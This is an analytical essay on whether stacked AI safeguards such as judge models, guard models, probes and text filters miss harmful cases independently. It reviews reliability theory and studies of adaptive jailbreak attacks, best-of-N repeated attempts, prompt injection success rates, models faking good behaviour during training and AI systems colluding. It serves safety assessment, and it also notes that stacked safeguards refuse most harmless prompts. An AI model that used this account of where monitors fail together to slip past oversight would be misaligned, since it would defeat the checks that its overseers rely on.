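Their model starts with all the programs that teams might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Suppose someone picks two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)², so their failures are independent *for that input*. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is an average over all inputs:

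joint failure rate = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate predicted under independence. The variance is never negative, so the average joint failure rate is at least as high as that prediction. The two are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

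The same algebra applies to two safeguards built in the same way. Suppose that one harmful case in ten is hard, and that each safeguard misses a hard case half the time and never misses the others. Each safeguard then has a miss rate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and assuming independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.0025. But both safeguards miss a hard case with probability 0.25, so the actual joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, ten times as high. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of difficulty.

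The second safeguard misses only 5% of all cases, but it misses half of those that the first one missed, because those cases are hard. Each further safeguard of the same kind halves the joint miss rate, whereas under independence it would cut the rate twentyfold. With three safeguards, the joint miss rate is 0.0125, a hundred times the 0.000125 expected under independence.

If two safeguards each miss 5% of cases, their joint miss rate can range from the independent value to the worst-case bound, depending on how difficulty is distributed across cases. If each safeguard independently has a 5% chance of missing any given case, both miss 0.25% of cases. If both always miss the same 5% of cases and no others, the joint miss rate is 5%, which is the worst-case bound.

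Even modest variation in difficulty can matter when miss rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an assumed distribution in which almost 99% of inputs caused no failures and no input defeated more than a tenth of the programs. The average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, independence called for five programs, while their model called for seventeen. (A majority vote fails when most of its programs fail, whereas a safeguard stack fails only when every layer does.)

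The result is an average over many possible pairs, and Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. The model is also hard to use for prediction. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) noted that estimating the difficulty of even one input would require running many separately developed programs on it. They concluded that assessors have to measure dependence rather than assume it.

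An assessor who can identify the hard cases can still multiply within the hard and easy groups separately. In the example, this gives the correct answer, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 × 0 = 0.025. This works only if difficulty is roughly constant within each group, which is hard to check.

### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's calculation assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty for each input, and the variance becomes a covariance:

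joint failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than it would if A and B failed independently.

Suppose that a tenth of cases are hard for safeguard A and a tenth are hard for safeguard B, and that each safeguard misses half of its hard cases and no others. The joint miss rate then depends on how many hard cases they share.

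| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence (0.0025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Better |
| One in ten | 0.0025 | Equal |
| Half | 0.0125 | 5 times higher |
| All | 0.025 | 10 times higher |

If a tenth of all cases are hard for safeguard B, independence requires that only a tenth of the cases that are hard for safeguard A also be hard for B. Two safeguards could differ on half of their hard cases, which most people would call diverse, and still miss five times as many cases together as multiplying their miss rates would predict.

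Littlewood and Miller described better-than-independent performance as theoretically possible. In a later review, Littlewood and colleagues reported a negative correlation in one experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but called the experiment rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They also warned against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a pair of A and B may fail more often than two versions of A.

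### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

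Before the experiment, every program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that this step would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random cases and checked the outputs against a reference program that had been tested several million times.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight failed. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would produce only about 126 such cases. The excess was far too large to be due to chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

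Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. The shared faults examined first each affected programs from both universities, so a single teacher or course could not explain them. In one of these faults, programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The overlap for this fault was as large as the failure counts allowed, which is what the worst-case bound assumes.

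By contrast, another shared fault rarely made programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed on the same case only eight times. So two safeguards can share a weakness and still rarely miss the same cases, and reading their designs would not reveal how often both miss the same case.

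Redundancy still helped on average, even though the programs did not fail independently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs failed about a tenth as often, on average, as single programs. But some of these trios were less reliable than some single programs, so the average would have been a poor guide to any particular system.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, reviewed this experiment and later work and observed that students and hobbyists had written much of the software in such studies, without the strict development process used for aircraft. They also described a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming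 website. In that study, using different programming languages made failures more diverse, but the benefit of several versions shrank as each version became more reliable. If safeguards behave the same way, independence will become a worse assumption as developers fix the easy misses and leave the hard ones.

### Yang's test of gates on agent actions

Yang's October 2026 study tested the independence assumption directly on AI safeguards, though without an adaptive attacker. Four judges, three from one vendor and one from another, evaluated 560 harmful actions from three collections.

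In the two pairs described earlier, two judges that each had a miss rate of 10.5% jointly missed 5.2%, while independence predicts 1.1%. The rule layer and one of those judges jointly missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. The pattern held across all pairs, with phi between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and between −0.04 and 0.04 for the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer.

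Yang summarises each stack with a number called its *multiplication-equivalent layers*. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the stack's joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate, g. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates, and in general it is their geometric mean. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate and solving for n gives

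n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n = ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent layer would. For the rule layer and the judge, g is about 0.119 and n is 2.06, equivalent to slightly more than two independent layers. The two safeguards in the hard-case example, which each have a miss rate of 0.05 and have a joint miss rate of 0.025, would count as 1.23 layers.

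In the worst case, when the safeguards' misses overlap completely, n equals ln(smallest miss rate)/ln(g), which exceeds 1 when the miss rates differ. Yang reports this minimum beside each result. In the table, a referral to a human counts as a miss.

| Stack | Actual layers | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor under complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 2 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
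| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 2 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 5 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The figure for all five layers is imprecise because it rests on only two joint misses. Still, four judges together were worth less than one judge combined with the rule layer. Yang also counted how many of the harmful actions that three judges had let through were caught by the rule layer and by the remaining judge. Across all four ways of choosing the three judges, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

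Using judges from different companies did not make them independent. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections. It gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers when paired with each of the other judges, much like pairs from one vendor, and 1.83 when paired with the rule layer.

Differences in difficulty could explain some of the judges' shared misses. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the layers outside the pair had missed it. This score accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied it and how referrals counted. The score may measure difficulty poorly, so the remainder is not necessarily due to a shared flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose attacker did adapt to the safeguards, also found that difficulty explained much of the association between the safeguards.

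Improving a layer can increase its correlation with the others. After Yang added the cloud-security rules, phi between the rule layer and every judge rose on the collection of outside cases. The judges had already caught all the actions that the rules newly blocked there, so a larger share of the rule layer's remaining misses were actions that the judges also missed.

### How far Yang's result goes

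Yang states that the study did not establish independence between the rule layer and the judges. A correlation near zero could mean there were too few joint misses to detect a real association, so Yang also tested whether any association was small enough to ignore. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2 before running the test.

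None of the four pairs passed. For three of them, 560 actions were too few to confirm independence even if the ratio had been exactly 1. The pair with the 1.3% joint miss rate had a 90% interval from 0.37 to 1.79, which is consistent with both a helpful negative association and a harmful positive one.

The contrast between rules and judges is also clearest when all three collections are combined. Within each collection, the rule layer's pairs had the higher estimates, but the margins of error overlapped. All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer, so Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from another team's benchmark. Every layer missed most of the snippets. On this benchmark, the rule layer's pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and the pairs of judges were still closer to complete overlap.

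The study compared only two kinds of mechanism, text-matching rules and general-purpose chat models. Yang had no data on human reviewers and did not test access controls or classifiers trained for one task. The results therefore don't show how much two mechanisms must differ before their misses become unrelated.

In 50 of one judge's 112 batches, the provider ran a different model version from the one Yang had requested. The rule layer's correlation with this judge was near zero for both versions (0.05 and −0.07). In deployment, though, an unnoticed version change could invalidate a joint test.

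Independence also doesn't guarantee that a layer is useful. The rule layer did badly on the outside collection, and it would have let through about half of what a judge missed even if its misses had been perfectly independent of the judge's.

### Comparing techniques by their failure modes

Some safeguards cannot be tested jointly because the failures that matter involve AI systems more capable than any that exist today. An assessor can still ask what conditions would defeat each safeguard. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai do this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which compares seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These are ways of training or designing a model rather than filters placed around it, but the same question about shared failures applies.

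They assess each technique against seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to bear the technique's cost
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations

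Three of the techniques share almost all their failure modes. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, one uses ratings from another AI, and one uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three belong to the same standard training process. For example, a model could defeat any of them by faking good behaviour, because each rewards the model for how it appears to behave.

Dung and Mai find debate and representation engineering a more promising combination. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. It does not depend on a judge's ability to evaluate answers, and colluding systems would not defeat it, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might. Dung and Mai conclude that the two together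 would cover almost all the conditions, though both techniques could still fail if training generalises dangerously. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, avoids that condition.

This is a reason to doubt that the three standard techniques fail independently, but it does not show how often they fail together. Dung and Mai give no probabilities for the seven conditions or for a technique's failure when one occurs, and they call the analysis exploratory. The number of conditions two techniques share does not measure how correlated their failures are, because they might share six that almost never arise or just one that is likely. Sharing a condition does not guarantee joint failure either, as the cosine fault in Knight and Leveson's programs showed.

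A single shared condition can nevertheless set a minimum on the probability that both techniques fail. If a condition that would certainly defeat both has a 1% chance of occurring, that probability is at least 1%. If each technique fails 5% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, a quarter of that minimum.

### Which pairs are close to independent

The best candidate for assuming independence is a layer of fixed rules paired with a judge model. Even for this pairing, the evidence better supports using a measured joint miss rate than multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. Yang's pair jointly missed seven of 560 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. A cautious assessor could use the upper end, 2.6%, as the pair's joint miss rate on actions like these. That is nearly twice the 1.4% from multiplication and about a quarter of the worst-case bound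 of 10.5%.

The assessor would need reason to think that the deployed system will face actions similar to those in the joint test. The rules must cover the relevant kinds of action, and hard cases must not be much more common than in the test. The developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the rules or the judge's model version.

A probe paired with a separate classifier is also a plausible candidate, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows only that their scores are less correlated than those of two classifiers. An assessor would need to know how often both miss the same attack. Yang's study provides no estimate for a rule layer or a judge paired with a human reviewer.

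Two general-purpose judge models should not receive credit for independence, whether or not they come from the same company. Separately developed safeguards that use the same method should not receive it either, unless a joint test shows that they rarely miss the same cases. The second layer may still be worth having in either case. Yang's two judges together missed half as many harmful actions as either did alone.

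All these judgments assume that nobody is searching for cases that defeat both layers. Yang warns that a developer facing an adaptive attacker cannot rely on a score close to two equivalent layers, because the attacker can aim for the few actions that both layers miss.

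## Whether an optimizing adversary produces the worst case

Yang's tests did not include an adaptive adversary, an attacker who changes the attack in response to what the safeguards catch. Some people argue that such an adversary makes the worst-case bound realistic, because anyone who can get past the strongest layer will find a version of the attack that also gets past the others. The joint miss rate of the filter, classifier and reviewer would then be 0.02, even if their ordinary mistakes were unrelated.

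The argument has four premises:

- The adversary can learn how the layers behave.
- The adversary can search for inputs that the layers miss.
- Whenever the adversary can beat the strongest layer, a single input can beat that layer and all the others.
- The layers miss the adversary's inputs at the rates that testers measured.

Against an optimizing adversary, the worst-case bound on the joint miss rate can be too high or too low. The stack does better than the bound if no single input gets past every layer, but the true joint miss rate may exceed the bound if the adversary's inputs are harder than the test cases.

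### What attackers can learn and find

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) argued that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. How much an attacker can learn depends on the deployment. A chatbot may refuse a request without revealing which layer caught it, whereas anyone can study a downloadable guard model at leisure. Hiding the layers may not help for long. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a safeguard pipeline one stage at a time.

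Attackers also differ in how hard they can search. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) contrasts vandalism by large crowds, which produces plenty of data, with one-off attacks by hostile governments, for which statistical extrapolation is close to impossible. An assessor therefore has to state which attackers a miss rate covers.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, which some security specialists doubt. They reasoned that "deliberate" describes how a system fails, but its owner still can't predict when the next attack will succeed, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the owner is uncertain about the attacker. They did see an important difference from accidents, in that attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A joint miss rate measured on new attacks can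 therefore be far too low for the days after one of them becomes public.

Whether one attack can beat every layer depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which should be able to keep the service going. Fires and floods at different sites are nearly independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all 13. Physically attacking every site would take close to 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so would guessing a separate password for each server. But an attacker who found the same back door in all of them would need hardly any extra effort to attack all 13 instead of one. An attacker might also be able to corrupt the whole set by breaking into any one server, in which case having 13 gives the attacker more targets.

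### The best-attack inequality

However capable the attacker is, there is a limit to what it can do to a stack. Write m_i(x) for the probability that layer i misses an input x, and S(x) for the probability that the whole stack misses it. An input gets through the stack only by getting past every layer, so S(x) can't exceed any of the m_i(x). It follows that

max over x of S(x) ≤ max over x of [min over i of m_i(x)] ≤ min over i of [max over x of m_i(x)].

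The left side is the success rate of the best attack on the stack. The right side is the lowest miss rate among the layers when each faces the attack that works best against it. So the best attack on the stack succeeds no more often than the best attack on the strongest layer alone. The last step applies a general rule about the order of maximising and minimising, which *Machine vs Machine* (2017) states for contests between attacks and defences in machine learning.

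The same reasoning works when testers count harmful goals instead of single inputs. Any input that achieves a goal through the stack must also get past the strongest layer. If the best attacks on the reviewer achieve 2 of 100 goals, attacks on the stack can achieve at most those two.

Unlike the upper Fréchet bound, the best-attack inequality still holds when the attacker sends each layer different prompts, as attack tests usually do.

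The bound assumes that the layers do not alter one another's behaviour and that each was tested against the strongest attack on it. If the filter rewrites a prompt before the reviewer sees it, the reviewer may miss a case that it would have caught in the original wording. If a tester stops searching for attacks too early, the layer's measured failure rate is too low, and so is the bound.

Even when both assumptions hold, the bound can be much too high. Suppose an attacker has only two usable wordings for each goal, a disguised one that the filter catches and a plain one that the classifier catches. The attacker can always beat either layer alone, so the worst-case bound on attack success is 1, but neither wording gets past both layers.

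Littlewood and Strigini used the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately seeking this effect by making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They studied intrusion detectors, which watch a network for signs of an attack, and calculated the worst-case bound separately for each kind of attack, as in the earlier document assistant example. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical detectors.

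| Kind of attack | Detector A's miss rate | Detector B's miss rate | Worst-case bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Kind 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If half the attacks are of each kind, the pair misses at most 0.035 of them. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the attackers control this mixture, so an assessor should expect them to move to kind 2. The bound then rises to 0.05, the maximum for any mixture of the two kinds. An assessor who knew only each detector's worst miss rate, 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, would have to use 0.30 as the bound. Testing by kind of attack therefore lowers the bound by a factor of six, even if the attacker chooses freely between the two kinds. The lower bound does not cover a third, untested kind.

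### Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on a seven-layer stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study directly tests the adversary argument on AI safeguards. They put their seven safeguards around two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The stack contained two statistical text filters, a guard model, two probes at different depths of the main model, and a standing instruction encouraging the model to refuse. The seventh safeguard runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses.

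The attacker knew which safeguards it faced and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main attack three times from fresh starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per configuration. They chose a weakly protected model, Vicuna-7B, as their main target because joint failures are hard to study when almost no attacks succeed. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts.

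They distinguished three quantities that people mix up when they say that safeguards "fail together".

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each safeguard separately, with different prompts | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both |
| Joint failure on a prompt | Sends both safeguards the same prompt | Whether both miss it |
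| Assembled miss rate | Attacks the complete stack | What gets through the system as deployed |

Shared vulnerability, measured by phi, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had an average phi of 0.62. No pair exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, and the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.09. Adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association. The overlap therefore isn't evidence that particular safeguards share a weakness, though this doesn't make them independent.

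Joint failure on the same prompt was misleading for a different reason. One text filter and one probe had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 test prompts, so both produced the same results as the unprotected model. Four of the seven safeguards changed the outcome for few prompts or none, while the guard model blocked 786. A high phi may mean that two safeguards are ineffective against the attack, not that they work in similar ways.

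A deployer needs to know a stack's overall miss rate, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured by attacking complete stacks. The table's prediction is the share of requests on which the attacker had beaten every member of the stack separately.

| Stack around Vicuna-7B | Attack success, assembled | Strongest member alone | Predicted from separate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
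| Six, without the guard model | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Two text filters | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Two probes | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| One text filter and the majority vote | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, and where a pair did slightly worse, the difference was within the margin of error. The six-layer stack let through 0.573 of attacks, compared with 0.647 for its strongest member and a predicted 0.473. The extra layers seem to have stopped some attacks, although the 95% intervals for the stack (0.51 to 0.62) and the strongest member (0.59 to 0.70) overlap slightly. With all seven safeguards, the attacker succeeded seven times in 300, compared with nine times against the guard model alone. There were too few successes to show whether the other six safeguards helped.

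Multiplying the success rates for the six layers gives about 0.14, a quarter of what the stack actually let through. But each rate includes the main model's own refusals, so the product counts them six times and isn't a fair test of independence. Assessors who multiply attack success rates measured on a protected model will make this mistake whether or not the safeguards are independent.

### Why the prediction from separate attacks was too low

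The best-attack inequality implies that the assembled rate should not exceed the prediction, because any request that can get through the stack can also get past each member. The assembled rate was higher than predicted in all five of the smaller stacks, so at least one of the inequality's assumptions must have failed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. Interactions could explain the gap for stacks containing the refusal instruction or the majority vote, which change what the model generates. They are a poor explanation for the two text filters, which only block a prompt or let it through.

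A likelier cause there is that each search succeeds on only some of the requests where it could have. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 0.74 of requests, with a phi of 0.62. The identity given earlier implies that both runs succeeded on only about 0.67 of requests. The prediction method would therefore credit two nonexistent safeguards with cutting attack success from 0.74 to 0.67. That drop is about the same size as the gaps for the pairs, which ranged from 0.067 to 0.087.

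The strongest member's rate was closer than the prediction to the assembled rate in all five of the smaller stacks. The same was true on the second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The six-layer stack's rate on that model was 0.063, compared with 0.053 for its strongest member and a predicted 0.013. The full seven-layer stack let nothing through in 300 attempts, but the attack succeeded only about 15% of the time on that model without any safeguards.

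These results support the worst-case bound for this stack, but they don't prove that attackers can always make layers fail together. On Vicuna-7B, five of the six weaker safeguards left attack success roughly where it was with no protection. A layer that stops almost nothing adds little protection, whatever its dependence on the other layers. The study doesn't include a pair of layers that each stop most attacks, which is the more important case for a developer.

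### When the measured miss rates are too low

The study also shows that a worst-case bound can easily be too lenient. On Vicuna-7B, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts from the main attack. One text filter blocked every prompt from one class of attack and none from another.

Testing against a single strong attack was not enough either. The guard model missed 3% of attempts under the main attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second family of attacks, it missed 19%, although the new attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The second family succeeded less often than the main attack against all the other safeguards and against the unprotected model, where its success rate was 22%. The guard model was therefore giving almost no protection against this attack.

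The strongest layer also changed. Against the second family it was the refusal instruction, which those attacks got past at a rate of 0.07, but the main attack had got past it three times in four. An attacker can use both families, which between them beat the guard model on 64 of 300 attempts, or 0.21. An assessor who had seen only the main attack would have relied on the guard model to credit the stack with a miss rate of at most 0.03, but an attacker using both families could beat that model seven times as often.

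Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any measure of diversity is specific to a particular combination of stack, adversary and target model. The majority-vote safeguard's effect, for example, differed between target models. On one set of identical prompts, it lowered attack success on Vicuna-7B from 0.76 to 0.54, but on the corresponding set for Llama-2, success was 0.15 without it and 0.17 with it.

### False refusals in the assembled stack

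Separate tests also underestimated how often the combined layers would refuse harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard around Vicuna-7B separately on 100 harmless prompts and found that at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had led the model to refuse. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

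The layers must therefore have altered one another's behaviour, which the best-attack inequality assumes they do not. This interaction made the system more cautious with harmless prompts, but it may not do the same with harmful ones. When interpreting the stack's low attack success, an assessor should also consider that a system that refuses five out of six harmless requests is safer partly because it does less.

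The study also tested only two small models from 2023, and each attack used a single message instead of a longer conversation. For most attacks, another language model judged whether the attack had succeeded. A human annotator agreed with that grader on 63 of 80 responses, chosen at random from those where the grader's repeated judgments all matched. Errors of that size could affect the differences of a few hundredths between stacks and their strongest members, but they could not account for the difference between the guard model's 0.03 and the unprotected model's 0.74.

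### Repeated attempts

A miss rate for one attempt is not the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt independently gets through with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 0.87 under the worst-case bound of 0.02 for the three-layer stack, and 0.01 under the independence estimate of 0.0001. An assessor who credits the stack with "stopping 98% of attacks" is therefore saying little about whether it would stop a persistent attacker.

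Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave evidence that repetition alone can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in their original wording. Their model-based judge found no harmful answers on a single try, but found at least one for half of the requests when they sampled 100 responses to each. A cruder check that only looked for standard refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, even though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated.

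Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. Unequal difficulty lowers the chance of eventual success. Suppose 2% of requests get through every time and the rest never do. The average miss rate is still 0.02, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on 2% of them, rather than the 87% the formula gives.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let each request have its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). After many attempts, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is approximately

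C × N^(−α),

where N is the number of attempts per request, and C and α depend on how difficulty varies. The share shrinks as a power of N, which is much slower than the formula for equal difficulty implies. With an average miss rate of 0.02 and beta parameters of 0.2 and 9.8, for example, the attacker succeeds on about 39% of requests after 100 attempts and 61% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts per request to predict success after 1,000. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

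Published tests of commercial models show the same slower growth for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page try to take control of the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts of equal difficulty would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so the shortfall is small at ten attempts and large at 100.

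Additional safeguards can still help somewhat after many attempts. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts even without the extra safeguards.

The simple formula also leaves out what a defender does between attempts. OscarD points out that a layer unlikely to stop an attack may still delay it, increase the resources it requires or alert the defender. If the operator of the three-layer stack closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker facing a miss rate of 0.02 has about a 10% chance of success per account, not 87%. An attacker with ten accounts gets 50 attempts and a 64% chance. The protection depends on how hard it is to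 open another account, which a joint miss rate does not measure. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also do better on later attempts than on the first.

### Whether measured correlation still matters

Online debate about layered AI safety has focused on whether correlations between safeguards matter when the threat is intelligent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that they matter a great deal, and that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the others. Critics reply that an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures coincide. They think AI safety should learn from fields that face such an adversary, since methods from other kinds of engineering may not carry over.

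An older version of this criticism appears in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. One character suggests encrypting a file of passwords, so that an attacker would have to steal both the file and the key. The other calls this "ordinary paranoia". The computer itself must be able to recover the passwords, so an attacker might trick it into doing so without stealing either.

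OscarD concedes that a sufficiently capable attacker might overcome any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one highly secure layer would be better. But OscarD thinks layers with less correlated failures could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack. In the comments, Chris Leong compared weak layers to a line of six children placed in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected to treating many weak layers and one strong layer as alternatives, because people in safety engineering add barriers knowing that even a very good one is not completely effective. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice.

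Others take the middle position that layering works until an AI system becomes capable enough to make the safeguards fail together. This is plausible, but nobody in the debate offers a way to tell how capable that is.

The critics are right that correlations measured on ordinary cases cannot justify a lower joint miss rate against an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation has the same limitation if the assessor fixes the mixture of attacks in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further and say that the analogy with redundant engineering components no longer holds here, because an opponent can see what the safeguards share and choose the cases accordingly.

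An attacker can make all the layers fail together only by finding an input that gets past every one and still does the intended harm. Such an input may not exist or may take too long to find. In the password example, one trick defeats both protections because the computer holds everything needed to undo them. Two root servers with different passwords and different software have no obvious shared weakness of this kind. Correlation under attack is therefore still worth measuring, provided the test attacker is at least as capable as the one the assessor is worried about.

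If an assessor has only separate attack tests, the lowest figure that the best-attack inequality supports is the strongest layer's miss rate under the most successful known attack. The assessor should add a margin for better attacks, which for the guard model would have had to be at least a factor of six. To claim a lower figure, the developer should let capable testers attack the assembled stack with more than one family of attacks and enough attempts to match a persistent attacker.

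## Common-cause factors as a middle estimate

For the three-layer stack of filter, classifier and reviewer, assuming independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.0001, and assuming worst-case dependence gives 0.02. Engineers who install redundant valves, sensors and pumps face the same gap. They usually settle on a figure in between by assuming that a fixed share of each component's failures has a cause that also disables the others. An assessor could do the same for AI safeguards, but would need a reason to pick one share over another.

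### What counts as a common cause

In a common-cause failure, several components fail at or near the same time because of one shared cause. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. If sand in a pipe wears out a valve, a second valve of the same design in the same pipe will probably wear out too. For safeguards, the root cause might be a request written in a script that the classifier cannot read, and the coupling factor might be training data that the classifier shares with the filter.

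Engineers usually treat cascades separately. In a cascade, one component's failure makes the next one fail, as when a filter rewrites a prompt and misleads the reviewer. Engineers also try to model any shared part they can name as its own component. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. That unit belongs in the system diagram, with its own failure rate. Likewise, if two safeguards run on the same server, the assessor should model a server outage directly. A common-cause factor covers the remaining shared causes, which are too many or too obscure to list.

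### The beta-factor model

The most widely used model has one extra number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a component's failures that the analyst assumes will take out its redundant partners too. Suppose two identical components each fail with probability Q. The model splits Q into two parts:

shared part = βQ

independent part = (1 − β)Q

Both components fail if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself, so

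joint failure probability ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The formula is approximate because the sum double-counts the rare cases in which a shared failure and two independent failures occur together. With Q = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.005 and the independent part is 0.045, so the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.007. That is nearly three times the 0.0025 expected under independence and about a seventh of the worst-case 0.05.

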